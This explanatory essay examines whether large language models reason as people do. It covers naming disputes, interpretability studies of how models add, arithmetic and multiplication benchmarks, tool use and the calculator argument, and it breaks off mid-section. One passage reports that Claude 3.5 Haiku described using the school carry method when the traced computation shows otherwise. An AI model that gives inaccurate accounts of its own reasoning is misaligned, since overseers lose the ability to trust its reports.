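# Do Large Language Models Reason as People Do? Errors, Reliability, Cost and the Comparison with Calculators

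## What is being asked when people ask whether a language model reasons?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and then usually trained further to answer requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers have argued since about 2022 over whether these systems reason, and they still disagree even though newer models have replaced the ones that started the argument. This is partly because "does it reason?" can mean several things, and evidence that settles the question in one sense may be irrelevant in another.

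### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each input token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026). After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", a well-trained model should give "deserved" or "expected" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. Software then picks one token, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation on the longer text, so an answer of five hundred tokens takes five hundred rounds.

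Training sets the weights, which are the numbers used in the model's arithmetic. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had about 175 billion of them. A separate program hides the next word of a real text, compares the model's probabilities with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. After enough text, the model writes fluently but is not yet a good assistant. Developers then train it further on conversations, and they pay people to choose the best of several replies so that the weights can be adjusted to make similar replies more likely. Nobody has to enter the rules of logic. A model learns whatever it does about inference because this helps it predict text or produce replies people prefer.

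In 2022 researchers found that models did better on simple logic and arithmetic problems if the prompt contained worked examples or just an instruction to think step by step. The text a model writes between the question and its final answer is called a chain of thought. It can help because every token the model writes becomes input for its next pass through its layers, so later passes can use partial results that have been written down. For example, a problem might ask how many eggs are left if someone buys six cartons of a dozen and nine eggs break. A model that must answer at once has to calculate 63 in a single pass, whereas a model that first writes "72" then only has to subtract nine.

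A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, without being prompted to. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024, according to the July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can compare a number with the known solution or run the code. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a chain of thought that reaches the right answer despite a bad step gets the same reward as a sound one.

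### Names that settle the matter in advance

"Chain of thought" and "reasoning model" are engineers' terms that came into use before anyone had shown that the model's text records thinking or that the model reasons. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticized such names as "wishful mnemonics". He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead a lot of people, himself most of all. He suggested renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether one could still convince anybody that it carried out some part of understanding.

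In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) applied the same criticism to the names of tests. One widely used set of tasks is called the General Language Understanding Evaluation. By 2021 the best programs had passed the human score on it, and headlines claimed that a machine had outperformed people at understanding language. The tasks covered only a narrow part of general language understanding, and the "human score" on such tests typically came from workers hired through an online marketplace.

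McDermott's exercise still works on the current vocabulary. If we take away the name "reasoning model", we are left with a language model that writes extra text before it answers and is right more often as a result. Hardly anyone disputes that description, but people disagree about what the word "reasoning" adds to it.

The writer Andy Masley (2026) also argues against too much caution in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*. He points out that people readily say a forklift lifts and a laptop computes, though only animals used to lift and "computer" was once a job title for humans. He thinks a human word does harm when it implies abilities the machine lacks, but that refusing the word also does harm when the refusal implies that the machine lacks abilities it has. Replacing human words with neutral labels such as G0034 prevents only the first mistake.

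### Performance, process and understanding

Consider a short deduction. Nobody on the night crew has a key to the archive. Dana has a key to the archive. Therefore Dana is not on the night crew. If the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. Suppose someone gives a language model the premises, asks whether Dana is on the night crew, and gets the answer "no".

One question is whether the model reaches conclusions that follow from what it was given. To test this performance, researchers give the model many problems, vary the wording, include some from which nothing follows, and mark the answers. Most research on the subject takes this form. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) describe reasoning broadly as drawing conclusions and making decisions from available knowledge. They note that researchers usually assess it from a model's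 outputs because its inner workings remain hard to read.

A separate question is whether the model reaches its answer by the kind of process that people use. A reasoner can reach the answer "no" in several ways. A person might picture the crew as a group with all the key-holders outside it, and then put Dana among the key-holders. A logic solver, a program that applies exact rules to symbols, might assume that Dana is on the crew, derive that she both has and lacks a key, and reject the assumption. Or the reasoner may have seen hundreds of puzzles in which "nobody" in the opening line went with "no" at the end, and answer from that cue. This last method is a crude kind of pattern matching, which means answering from the resemblance of the whole problem, including its content, to past cases, rather than from its abstract structure alone.

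All three routes give the right answer here, so the answer doesn't show which one was used. Suppose instead that Dana does *not* have a key. Nothing then follows about whether she works nights, so the person with the mental picture and the logic solver should both report that the answer can't be determined, while the follower of cues still answers "no".

BERT, an early language model, scored close to humans on a test that involved picking which of two statements fitted an everyday argument. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, report that one research group then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the correct choice. When the researchers altered the items so that these words no longer gave the answer away, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. BERT was far weaker than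 the models of 2026, and its failure is not evidence that they work the same way, but it shows that a model can score highly through a process that nobody would call reasoning.

Mitchell tells an older story to the same effect in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026. Clever Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who answered sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if he could not see the questioner or if the questioner did not know the answer, because he had been reading faces. In both stories the process mattered in practice because it determined in which situations the good performance would stop.

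Understanding is harder to define. The question is whether the model draws a conclusion *because* it grasps the reasons for it. A student who has memorised the rule "no A is B, x is B, so x is not A" can apply it to Dana, or to nonsense words, without ever making a mistake. The procedure is valid, and people do use it. But the student may be unable to explain why the rule works, or to say whether the conclusion would still hold if one member of the night crew had been given a key yesterday. Mitchell and Krakauer tie human understanding to concepts, meaning internal models of things and their causes that let people predict, generalise, imagine how things might have gone otherwise, and explain themselves to others. They leave open whether a vast store of statistical correlations could serve the same purposes, or might even count as a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

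Prominent researchers disagree about whether training on text could produce such a grasp. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network that learns to predict text accurately is learning a model of the world the text describes. In 2022 the philosopher Jacob Browning and the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Mitchell, who reports both views in The Yale Review, leans towards Browning and LeCun. Unlike a model trained on text, people have bodies, look for information, intervene in the world and care what happens to them. It is much less clear whether grasping why Dana is not on the night crew requires any of that, and philosophers disagree about what grasping a reason consists in.

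A thoroughly human process can also produce a wrong answer. A tired clerk might misread "nobody" as "somebody" and put Dana on the night crew, but would see the mistake at once if someone pointed to the word. A pocket calculator almost always gets sums right, but it works quite unlike a person, and hardly anyone thinks it understands anything.

### Two yardsticks

"As people do" is ambiguous too. It can mean reasoning that meets the standards people set for themselves, the rules of logic and probability, or it can mean reasoning the way people actually do, including their mistakes. In another version of the example, *some* of the night crew have a key to the archive, and Dana has a key. It doesn't follow that she is on the night crew, since other staff may have keys as well, but a person in a hurry may still say that she is. A model that gives the same answer reasons as people do in the second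 sense but not the first, and the reverse is true of a model that declines to answer.

The research literature uses both standards. In their survey, Song and colleagues trace many of the failures to two sources. Sometimes models lack a skill that people have. For example, earlier information interferes with a model's recall of later updates much more than it does with a person's. In other cases models reproduce well-known human biases, such as anchoring, in which whatever came first weighs too heavily on the judgement, or framing, in which two logically equivalent wordings get different answers. All of these are faults by the standard of logic, so the survey is consistent in listing them together. But a critic who wants to argue from the survey that models do not reason as people do can cite the interference, not the biases that people share.

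Sceptics and defenders both switch between the standards, often within a single argument. A sceptic counts a blunder on a school problem against a model because no competent adult would make it, then counts anchoring against it too, although competent adults anchor all the time. A defender excuses the blunder because people also make mistakes, then cites a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which almost no human being could win. All of these facts may be correct, but they cannot count for or against a model if the standard changes with the result.

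Even if human reasoning is the standard, the result depends on which people the model is compared with. They could be paid online workers, experts or tired experts, and the model may do better than some and worse than others. People also use different methods. They rely on memorised steps, rules of thumb and analogies with problems they have solved before, and only sometimes on deduction. So a finding that a model matches patterns does not by itself show that its process differs from ours. For the processes to differ, the model would have to match patterns where people do something else, or match different patterns.

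### The dispute from 2022 to late 2026

In 2022, language-processing researchers were almost evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 480 survey respondents, 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed, as Mitchell and Krakauer report. Reasoning models arrived two years later, and the disagreement sharpened. During 2025, researchers at Apple reported that such models collapsed on puzzles past a certain size, and in the same year models reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with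 several proof-checking programs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) made ironic use of a dismissive label for language models, coined in 2021, in his title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. So many readers missed the irony that he had to add a note explaining it.

The best-known doubters mostly question how the models reach their answers rather than how well they perform, so they had little to retract. In her summary for Quanta Magazine, Mitchell first concedes that reasoning models work, then objects that they learn and reason in ways very different from ours and may be right for the wrong reasons. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, offers the working hypothesis that the models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which is closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. On this view,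 the chain of thought is like mumbling to oneself to jog the memory. Of the three, only Gary Marcus questions performance, specifically how far it extends. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but added that it had taken months of guidance from a gifted mathematician as well as Lean, a proof checker with no counterpart in fields like medicine. He compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

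On the other side, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI makes the boldest claim about process. Speaking to Quanta Magazine about a geometry problem that one of the company's models had solved in May 2026, he maintained that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and invited doubters to read its chain of thought. But OpenAI had released a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so it is poor evidence for a claim about process. Bubeck also told the magazine that discussing what models can do was more productive than discussing why, which sets process aside. Masley claims less than Bubeck about process but more about understanding. He holds that current models really think and understand, but he does not say that they have minds like ours, or assume or argue that they have experiences. He argues that thinking and understanding in people mostly do not depend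 on consciousness. Where they do, he argues, they depend on information being available to many parts of the mind at once, which he thinks current models can replicate.

Mitchell and Masley disagree less than their headlines suggest. Neither believes that models work the way people do. They differ over whether a process unlike ours can amount to understanding, and over what to expect next. Masley objects that people who deny that models think go on to infer that a model must fail whenever it has to extend a line of reasoning to a new case. Mitchell wants models to reach right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust those answers, including in fields where nobody can readily check them. Experiments can test a model on an unfamiliar problem much more easily than they can detect whether it grasps reasons.

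## How do a calculator, a person and a language model each do a sum?

A calculator, an adult with a pencil and a recent language model will all answer 95 when given 36 + 59. They use different methods, and each method has its own weaknesses, which appear with longer numbers.

### The calculator

A calculator represents numbers in binary, where each column is worth twice the one to its right, so 36 is 100100 (32 + 4) and 59 is 111011 (32 + 16 + 8 + 2 + 1).

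| | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry from the right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 59 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum (95) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A small circuit called a full adder handles each column. It receives the two digits and the carry from the right. It outputs a 1 if an odd number of these three are 1, and it sends a carry to the left if at least two are. Here only the 32s column produces a carry. Many pocket calculators instead store each decimal digit separately in four bits. They add 6 and 9 to get 1111, which is fifteen. Because this exceeds nine, a correcting circuit turns it into a 5 and a carry.

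An adding circuit with three inputs has only eight possible input combinations, so an engineer can check every one, and adding longer numbers only takes more copies of the same circuit. A weak battery or a broken part can spoil a sum, but a sum with many carries is no more likely to go wrong than one with none. Other errors occur because the calculator holds a limited number of digits, and anyone who knows that number can predict them. An eight-digit calculator cannot show the answer to 99,999,999 + 1. If it stores 1 ÷ 3 as 0.3333333, multiplying by 3 gives 0.9999999, and adding 0.4 to 12,345,678 leaves 12,345,678.

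### The person

To add 36 and 59, most adults recall that 6 + 9 is 15, write the 5, carry the 1, recall that 3 + 5 is 8, and add the 1 to get 9. They need to remember only 55 single-digit sums, if 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 count as one, and a procedure for applying them column by column.

Children who have not yet memorized the addition table switch adaptively among at least five strategies as they learn to add, according to research reviewed in *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025). In 1972 the psychologists Guy Groen and John Parkman found that first-graders took about 0.4 seconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller of two digits, as if they were counting up from the larger one. For adults the increase was about 0.02 seconds, which is too fast for counting and suggests that they mostly remember the answer.

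Adults are slower and less accurate when adding large digits than small ones. Carrying also slows them down and causes more errors, because they have to hold the 1 in mind while they recall the next addition fact. Longer sums and carries also require more steps. A two-digit sum without a carry takes two small additions, 36 + 59 takes three, and a ten-digit sum with a carry out of every column takes nineteen. People can write the carried 1 above the next column instead of holding it in mind, but they still have to remember to add it.

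People also have a rough sense of size. Rahman and Mishra cite a proposal that humans have two number systems, one that approximates quantities and develops before speech, and a verbal one for exact calculation. Approximating helps people catch mistakes. A child adding two numbers below 100 may forget to carry and write 8 and then 15, giving 815. Anyone who expects the sum to be less than 200 can see that this is wrong.

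### Inside the model

A language model has no adding circuit of this kind. The chips that run it do billions of exact additions a second, but those combine the model's weights, and none of them is 36 + 59. Researchers study how the model does the sum by looking for patterns in the numbers it computes between input and output, then altering those patterns partway through. If a pattern plays a part in the sum, altering it should change the answer in a predictable direction. This test helps researchers rule out patterns that merely accompany right answers.

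Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024, does this sum. They built a substitute network that imitates the model using about 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They tracked which features influenced which others as the network produced the answer.

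Researchers who traced a model adding 36 and 59 found parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, as features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. Another path finds the last digit, as features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate a feature for that pair, which makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together the paths give 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5. Like an adult, the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, but the traced paths contain no carried 1.

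To test this account, the Anthropic team suppressed features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, so the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91. The exact wrong digits are hard to explain, but the paths also stayed separate when the team suppressed the features for the inputs' rough size, which did not affect the last-digit path.

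The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also responds in text with no plus sign. In one case, the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the correct year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. If the model had only memorised strings such as "36+59=95", we would not expect it to use the same feature here.

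The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the school method, which would have appeared in many human-written explanations in its training text, but it doesn't match the paths the researchers had traced. They estimate that tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model computes.

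Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from a different point, the way a model represents a number. They studied three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Inside them, a number *a* looks like a point on a generalised helix. The helix combines a straight line, on which position grows with *a*, and four circles, on which position is given by

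cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each circle works like a dial. To add 36 and 59 on the dial with ten marks, start at 6 and turn nine marks, which passes the top and ends at 5, the last digit of the sum. The dial with two marks shows that the sum is odd, and the one with a hundred marks ends at 95. The straight line gives the sum's rough size.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum, such as 12 + 59, and replaced its internal state for 12 with the helix they had fitted for 36. If the model uses the information in the helix, its score for 95, the answer to 36 + 59, should rise. In GPT-J, the score for the new answer rose by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the complete original state and 3.09 when they used an ordinary polynomial curve with as many terms. Helices fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.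 They could not isolate the step that turns two helices into the helix of their sum, although they suspect the model uses the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. On some other tasks, such as whole-number division, the helix explained the model's behaviour less well than a generic statistical summary did.

A few months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had described arithmetic in some of the same models as a "bag of heuristics". They examined individual neurons, the smallest units in a layer, and found that about 200 per layer were enough to produce the answers. Most of these followed simple rules. One neuron, for example, was active whenever the result lay between 150 and 180, as it does for 226 − 68, and slightly raised the score of every number in that range. Other neurons responded to even numbers or to particular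 remainders. No single rule yields 158, but together the small increases give it the highest score.

They too tested the idea by switching off neurons. Switching off all the neurons that followed one rule cut accuracy by 29 points on average, from about 95%, on the sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. The remaining rules still supported the right answer. They also found that, on sums the model got wrong, the applicable rules gave the correct number a weaker total push, though there were no fewer of them than on sums it got right.

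The "trigonometry" and "bag of heuristics" accounts are closer than their names suggest. If a model represents numbers as positions on dials, neurons that respond to odd results or to results in a certain range are roughly what we would expect. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's important neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance, so it may also use rules that the helix doesn't capture. All three studies found a mixture of approximate size and exact remainders. This resembles the two human number systems more than the carry method, although people mostly use their sense of size to judge an answer, while the models use approximate size to produce one. The evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier and from sums short enough to do in one pass. Models that process numbers digit by digit must work at least partly differently.

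### Longer sums

A person adds from right to left and so knows each carry before needing it, but a language model normally writes its answer from left to right. To answer 36 + 59, it writes the 9 of 95 first, although that digit depends on the carry from 6 + 9, a total the model has not yet written. In a long sum, a carry may have to travel across many columns.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of random numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Every model without a tool became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% from GPT-5.

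In a close carry error, the model misjudges a column whose sum only just reaches ten or just falls short. The units of 36 + 53 add up to 9, so a model that carries anyway will start its answer with a 9 instead of an 8. These mistakes occurred roughly independently in each such column, so longer numbers gave more chances to fail. In a misalignment error, the model adds digits from the wrong columns, as if one number had slid sideways. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokens hold three digits each, and numbers of other lengths end in a token with only one or two.

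People make similar mistakes when they forget a carry or misalign the columns. But no person adds more accurately when the numbers have 60 digits instead of 59.

### Long multiplication

Early language models were known for failing at multiplication. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* that GPT-4 and Llama-3.2 90B, a large open model from Meta, still failed to multiply two four-digit numbers. A transformer is the network design behind nearly all language models.

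In 36 × 59, the units digit needs one product, 6 × 9 = 54, which gives a 4 and a carry of 5. The tens digit needs two products and that carry, 3 × 9 + 6 × 5 + 5 = 62, which gives a 2 and a carry of 6. The remaining product and the carry give 3 × 5 + 6 = 21, so the answer is 2,124. In general, if the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right, are *a*₀, *a*₁, … and *b*₀, *b*₁, …, the total for column *k* is the sum of all products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*, plus the carry from the column before. A middle column has the most products, and the carry into it depends on every column to its right.

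Bai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. With standard training on questions and answers, under 1% of the answers were entirely correct, and a network with six times as many layers did no better. About 81% of the individual digits were correct. The network learned the digits at either end but stopped improving on the middle ones.

The same small network reached 100% accuracy when its training examples at first included written working, which the researchers gradually removed. For 36 × 59, the working might be 324, then 1,800, then their total. By the end the network wrote only the answer, but it had learned to store products of digit pairs at early positions and fetch them when a later digit needed them. In another version, the researchers left out the working and added a training signal that rewarded the network for tracking the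 running total, and accuracy reached 99%. The network was therefore big enough to do the multiplication, but ordinary training didn't lead it to a method that worked.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that long multiplication links distant digits only because the problem is written on a single line. If the digits are laid out in a grid, each step involves only neighbouring digits. Wei trained a network with only 321 adjustable numbers on binary numbers of two to six digits. The network applied the same local rule repeatedly to a grid, and it then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits without an error in the test.

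Wei supplied much of the method behind this result. The grid already contained the product of every pair of digits, and the network's design limited it to local steps. Five other designs, including a transformer, learned the single step perfectly on the same grid but failed when they had to repeat it on longer numbers. Children get similar help when a teacher gives them squared paper and shows them where to write each digit. Layout clearly matters, but a language model has to process numbers as they appear in a line of text.

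When language models multiply without writing out their working, their wrong answers are often close. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. Accuracy fell as the number of carries rose. When the model got the tens digit wrong, its digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. This would fit a model that tracks whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than it tracks the exact digit. However, the Llama and Gemma models in the test showed no such pattern.

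Another predictor of failure is the total number of digits in the two numbers multiplied by how many of those digits are not zero. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that this load predicts accuracy well whether the model receives the problem as text, a picture or sound. The load is 16 for 36 × 59 and 64 for two four-digit numbers with no zeros. People would presumably find the second problem harder for much the same reason, since it takes sixteen single-digit multiplications instead of four.

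Writing out the working helps only if each step is small. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a network of about 10.6 million weights learned to split a product into parts. For 983 × 43, it worked out that 900 × 40 is 36,000, and it generally got the single-digit facts and the zeros right. But it then had to add all the parts on one line, up to nine of them in the longest problems, and it gave 43,992 instead of 42,269. It got none of the multi-digit products in the strict test right. A person adding a long column mentally might make the same kind of mistake, and the usual remedy is to write down a subtotal. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) divides the work further, training a model separately on multiplying two digits, adding the carry, picking out a digit and attaching it to the result.

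Large current models can multiply much longer numbers than GPT-4, which failed at four-digit multiplication. *LLM Mental Math*, a small, informal test, consists of seven products, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 10.

It is harder to say how much changed in the last year. In the earlier run, described in *are llms any good at mental math*, average accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest product to zero on the hardest, the only one OpenAI's reasoning models missed. But the answer key for that product was wrong because the program that made it had rounded the answer, which has eighteen digits, more than ordinary JavaScript numbers can hold exactly. A model that multiplied correctly would have been marked wrong.

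### Rounding errors and wrong methods

Everyday calculations add another difficulty, since the problem is stated in words and the answer often has decimals. The ORCA benchmark, by Herambourg, Siuda and Smietanska (2025), contains 500 such tasks from finance, physics, health, statistics and other fields. Five models from late 2025, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got between 45% and 63% right. The three researchers work for Omni Calculator, which publishes online calculators, and they took the correct answers from its software. They therefore had a commercial interest in low scores, and the marking depends on how the software rounds. The results shouldn't be dismissed for these reasons, but it matters what counted as an error.

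Rounding accounted for 35% of the mistakes and faulty calculation for 33%. If someone borrows 200,000 at 5% a year, the first month's interest is 833.33. A model that rounds the monthly rate to 0.0042 before multiplying uses the right method but gets 840. A model that doesn't divide the yearly rate by twelve gets 10,000. A bank would reject both answers, but only the second suggests that the model misunderstood the question. If rounding caused the same share of the best model's mistakes, it would account for about 13 of the 37 points that model lost. Without rounding errors, the model would then have been right on roughly 76% of the tasks.

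A more lenient marking rule can raise scores. Rahman and Mishra asked for three decimal places but gave the point if the first two were correct. In tests around the start of 2025, the five models in their main study all scored at least 86% on 25 basic arithmetic problems, though three others had missed the 80% needed for inclusion. Their problems were also easier and were mostly bare sums, so the gap between the two sets of scores is weak evidence of which models calculate better.

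### Handing the sum to a calculator

Many current systems can run a short program or call a calculator instead of producing the digits themselves. Bai and colleagues caution that some commercial models that multiply well may be doing this, so a right answer from a chatbot does not necessarily show what the model can do unaided.

Code execution greatly improves accuracy on long sums. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a few lines of Python to do the addition. Its accuracy held up as the numbers grew, while that of every other system dropped well below 100%. A program given the right numbers doesn't misalign digits or miss carries. The remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the tool, or used it and then miscopied the result. People make the same mistakes when they do a sum in their heads when they should use a calculator, or write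 down 59 when the display shows 95.

A calculator also can't check whether it has been given the right problem. If someone wants the difference between 36 and 59 but presses plus, it shows 95, the correct sum. If they also enter 590 instead of 59, it shows 626, which is correct for the numbers entered. In ORCA's loan-like tasks, a tool would remove most of the multiplication errors and could keep every decimal place until the end. The model would still have to choose the formula, convert a yearly rate into a monthly one, and decide how many decimal places the person wants. People who use pocket calculators have always had to do this part themselves, which is one reason few people would say that a calculator reasons.

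The last safeguard is to notice an absurd result. A rough estimate is little help against the unaided mistakes that Bolton and colleagues measured, because a product that is 1% out looks plausible. Mistakes in using a tool are often much bigger and so easier to catch this way. For example, an extra zero or a multiplication sign in place of a plus can put the answer out by a factor of ten or more. Claude 3.5 Haiku computed a rough estimate on its way to 95, but that doesn't show that a model will compare its estimate with a tool's result, or reject the result when the two disagree.

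## Can reliability alone show that something reasons?

A pocket calculator is better at sums than nearly everyone, but hardly anyone thinks it reasons. Some people conclude that a language model's high test score shows nothing about reasoning, because a calculator would score higher on sums. Others use the same comparison to argue that a model that gets sums wrong has not learned arithmetic, because a calculator gets them right. No model could pass if judged by both rules, since its errors would count against it but its successes would never count in its favor.

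### The calculator argument

The first lesson rests on an argument with four premises (1, 2, 4 and 5) and two conclusions (3 and 6):

1. A calculator does sums more reliably than a person.
2. A calculator does not reason.
3. Therefore something can be more reliable than a person at a task and still not reason.
4. People make mistakes.
5. People reason.
6. Therefore something can reason without being perfectly reliable.

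So reliability is not sufficient for reasoning, and perfection is not necessary. Both steps are valid, because a single counterexample refutes a general rule. The second premise, that a calculator does not reason, is the most open to dispute. If reasoning means only reaching conclusions that follow from what one was given, a calculator does it very well within its narrow range, since 95 follows from 36 + 59. Someone who cares only about performance could therefore reject the premise and say that a calculator reasons, but only about sums. People who accept the premise must be thinking of how the answer is reached, or of a grasp of reasons.

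Ludwig Wittgenstein gave one reason to think that reliability is not enough. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* he asked whether a calculating machine calculates, and imagined one that had come into existence by accident. When someone happens to press its keys, or an animal walks over them, it produces the product of 25 and 20. The answer is right, and would be right every time. But Wittgenstein thought it essential to mathematics that people also use its signs "in mufti", or in civilian life, where 500 might be a number of bricks or a sum of money. The accidental machine's signs have no such use, and making it more accurate would not give them one. A language model writes about bricks and loans as well as numerals, but a follower of Wittgenstein could answer that people still do the building and borrowing.

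The calculator argument shows that reliability isn't sufficient for reasoning, but reliability can still be evidence of it, as a fever is evidence of flu. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could explain the reliability. A calculator adds reliably because engineers built a circuit for adding. If it also gave sound advice on leases and spotted the flaw in an alibi, and nobody had built circuits for those tasks, we would need another explanation. Good performance on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks is therefore much better evidence of reasoning than perfect performance on one operation.

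### When a calculator is right and a model is wrong

In *Math is hard*, Marcus compares calculators with MathGLM, an early model with two billion weights that its developers trained on 50 million arithmetic problems. MathGLM got 85.16% of products of two five-digit numbers right, while ChatGPT got 5.43% at the time and any pocket calculator would get 100%. MathGLM also did worse as the numbers got longer. Marcus concludes that it was generalising from similar examples and had never learned the algorithm for multiplication, which is built into a calculator.

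People who know the method also make mistakes. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 single-digit multiplications. Suppose a person gets each one right 99.36% of the time, independently of the others, and makes no mistakes in the additions. They would then get the whole product right 0.9936²⁵, or about 85%, of the time. For two eight-digit numbers, which need 64 multiplications, the figure is about 66%. This person knows the method, yet matches MathGLM's score and shows a similar decline as the numbers get longer. So MathGLM's lower accuracy than a calculator and its decline on longer numbers don't show that it lacks the method.

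MathGLM can't have memorised most of its answers either. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers. Even if every training problem had been a different five-digit product, and the model had treated 47,323 × 19,223 and 19,223 × 47,323 as the same problem, training would have covered little more than 1% of those pairs. The model had generalised in some way, and the dispute is over how it did so.

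Marcus's better argument is that the model did best on problems in or near its training set. A person's slips depend on attention and the number of steps, and hardly at all on whether the person has seen those particular numbers before. If a model failed more often on one five-digit product than another because similar numbers were rare in its training, slips would not explain the difference. But in the results he discusses, the longer problems had more steps and were also less well covered by the training examples, so either could explain the decline in accuracy. His general claim that pure language models "remain stuck" now looks doubtful, because several models of 2026 got every product right in an informal test with numbers of up to nine digits, though he could fairly ask how they did it.

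The comparison with a calculator also compares a general system with a narrow one. A calculator doesn't have to read a question or decide whether to multiply. People who know arithmetic are also less reliable than a calculator, so a model's lower reliability doesn't show that it hasn't learned arithmetic. To find out whether a model has learned a method, it makes more sense to compare it with people who know the method and people who don't.

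### Slips and malfunctions

The reply that people slip relies on a distinction between competence and performance that the linguist Noam Chomsky made familiar. Competence is what someone knows how to do, and performance is what they manage on a particular occasion, given limited memory and distractions. But to call a mistake a slip, we need to know what the person was supposed to be doing. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that nothing in a machine itself determines what it is supposed to be doing.

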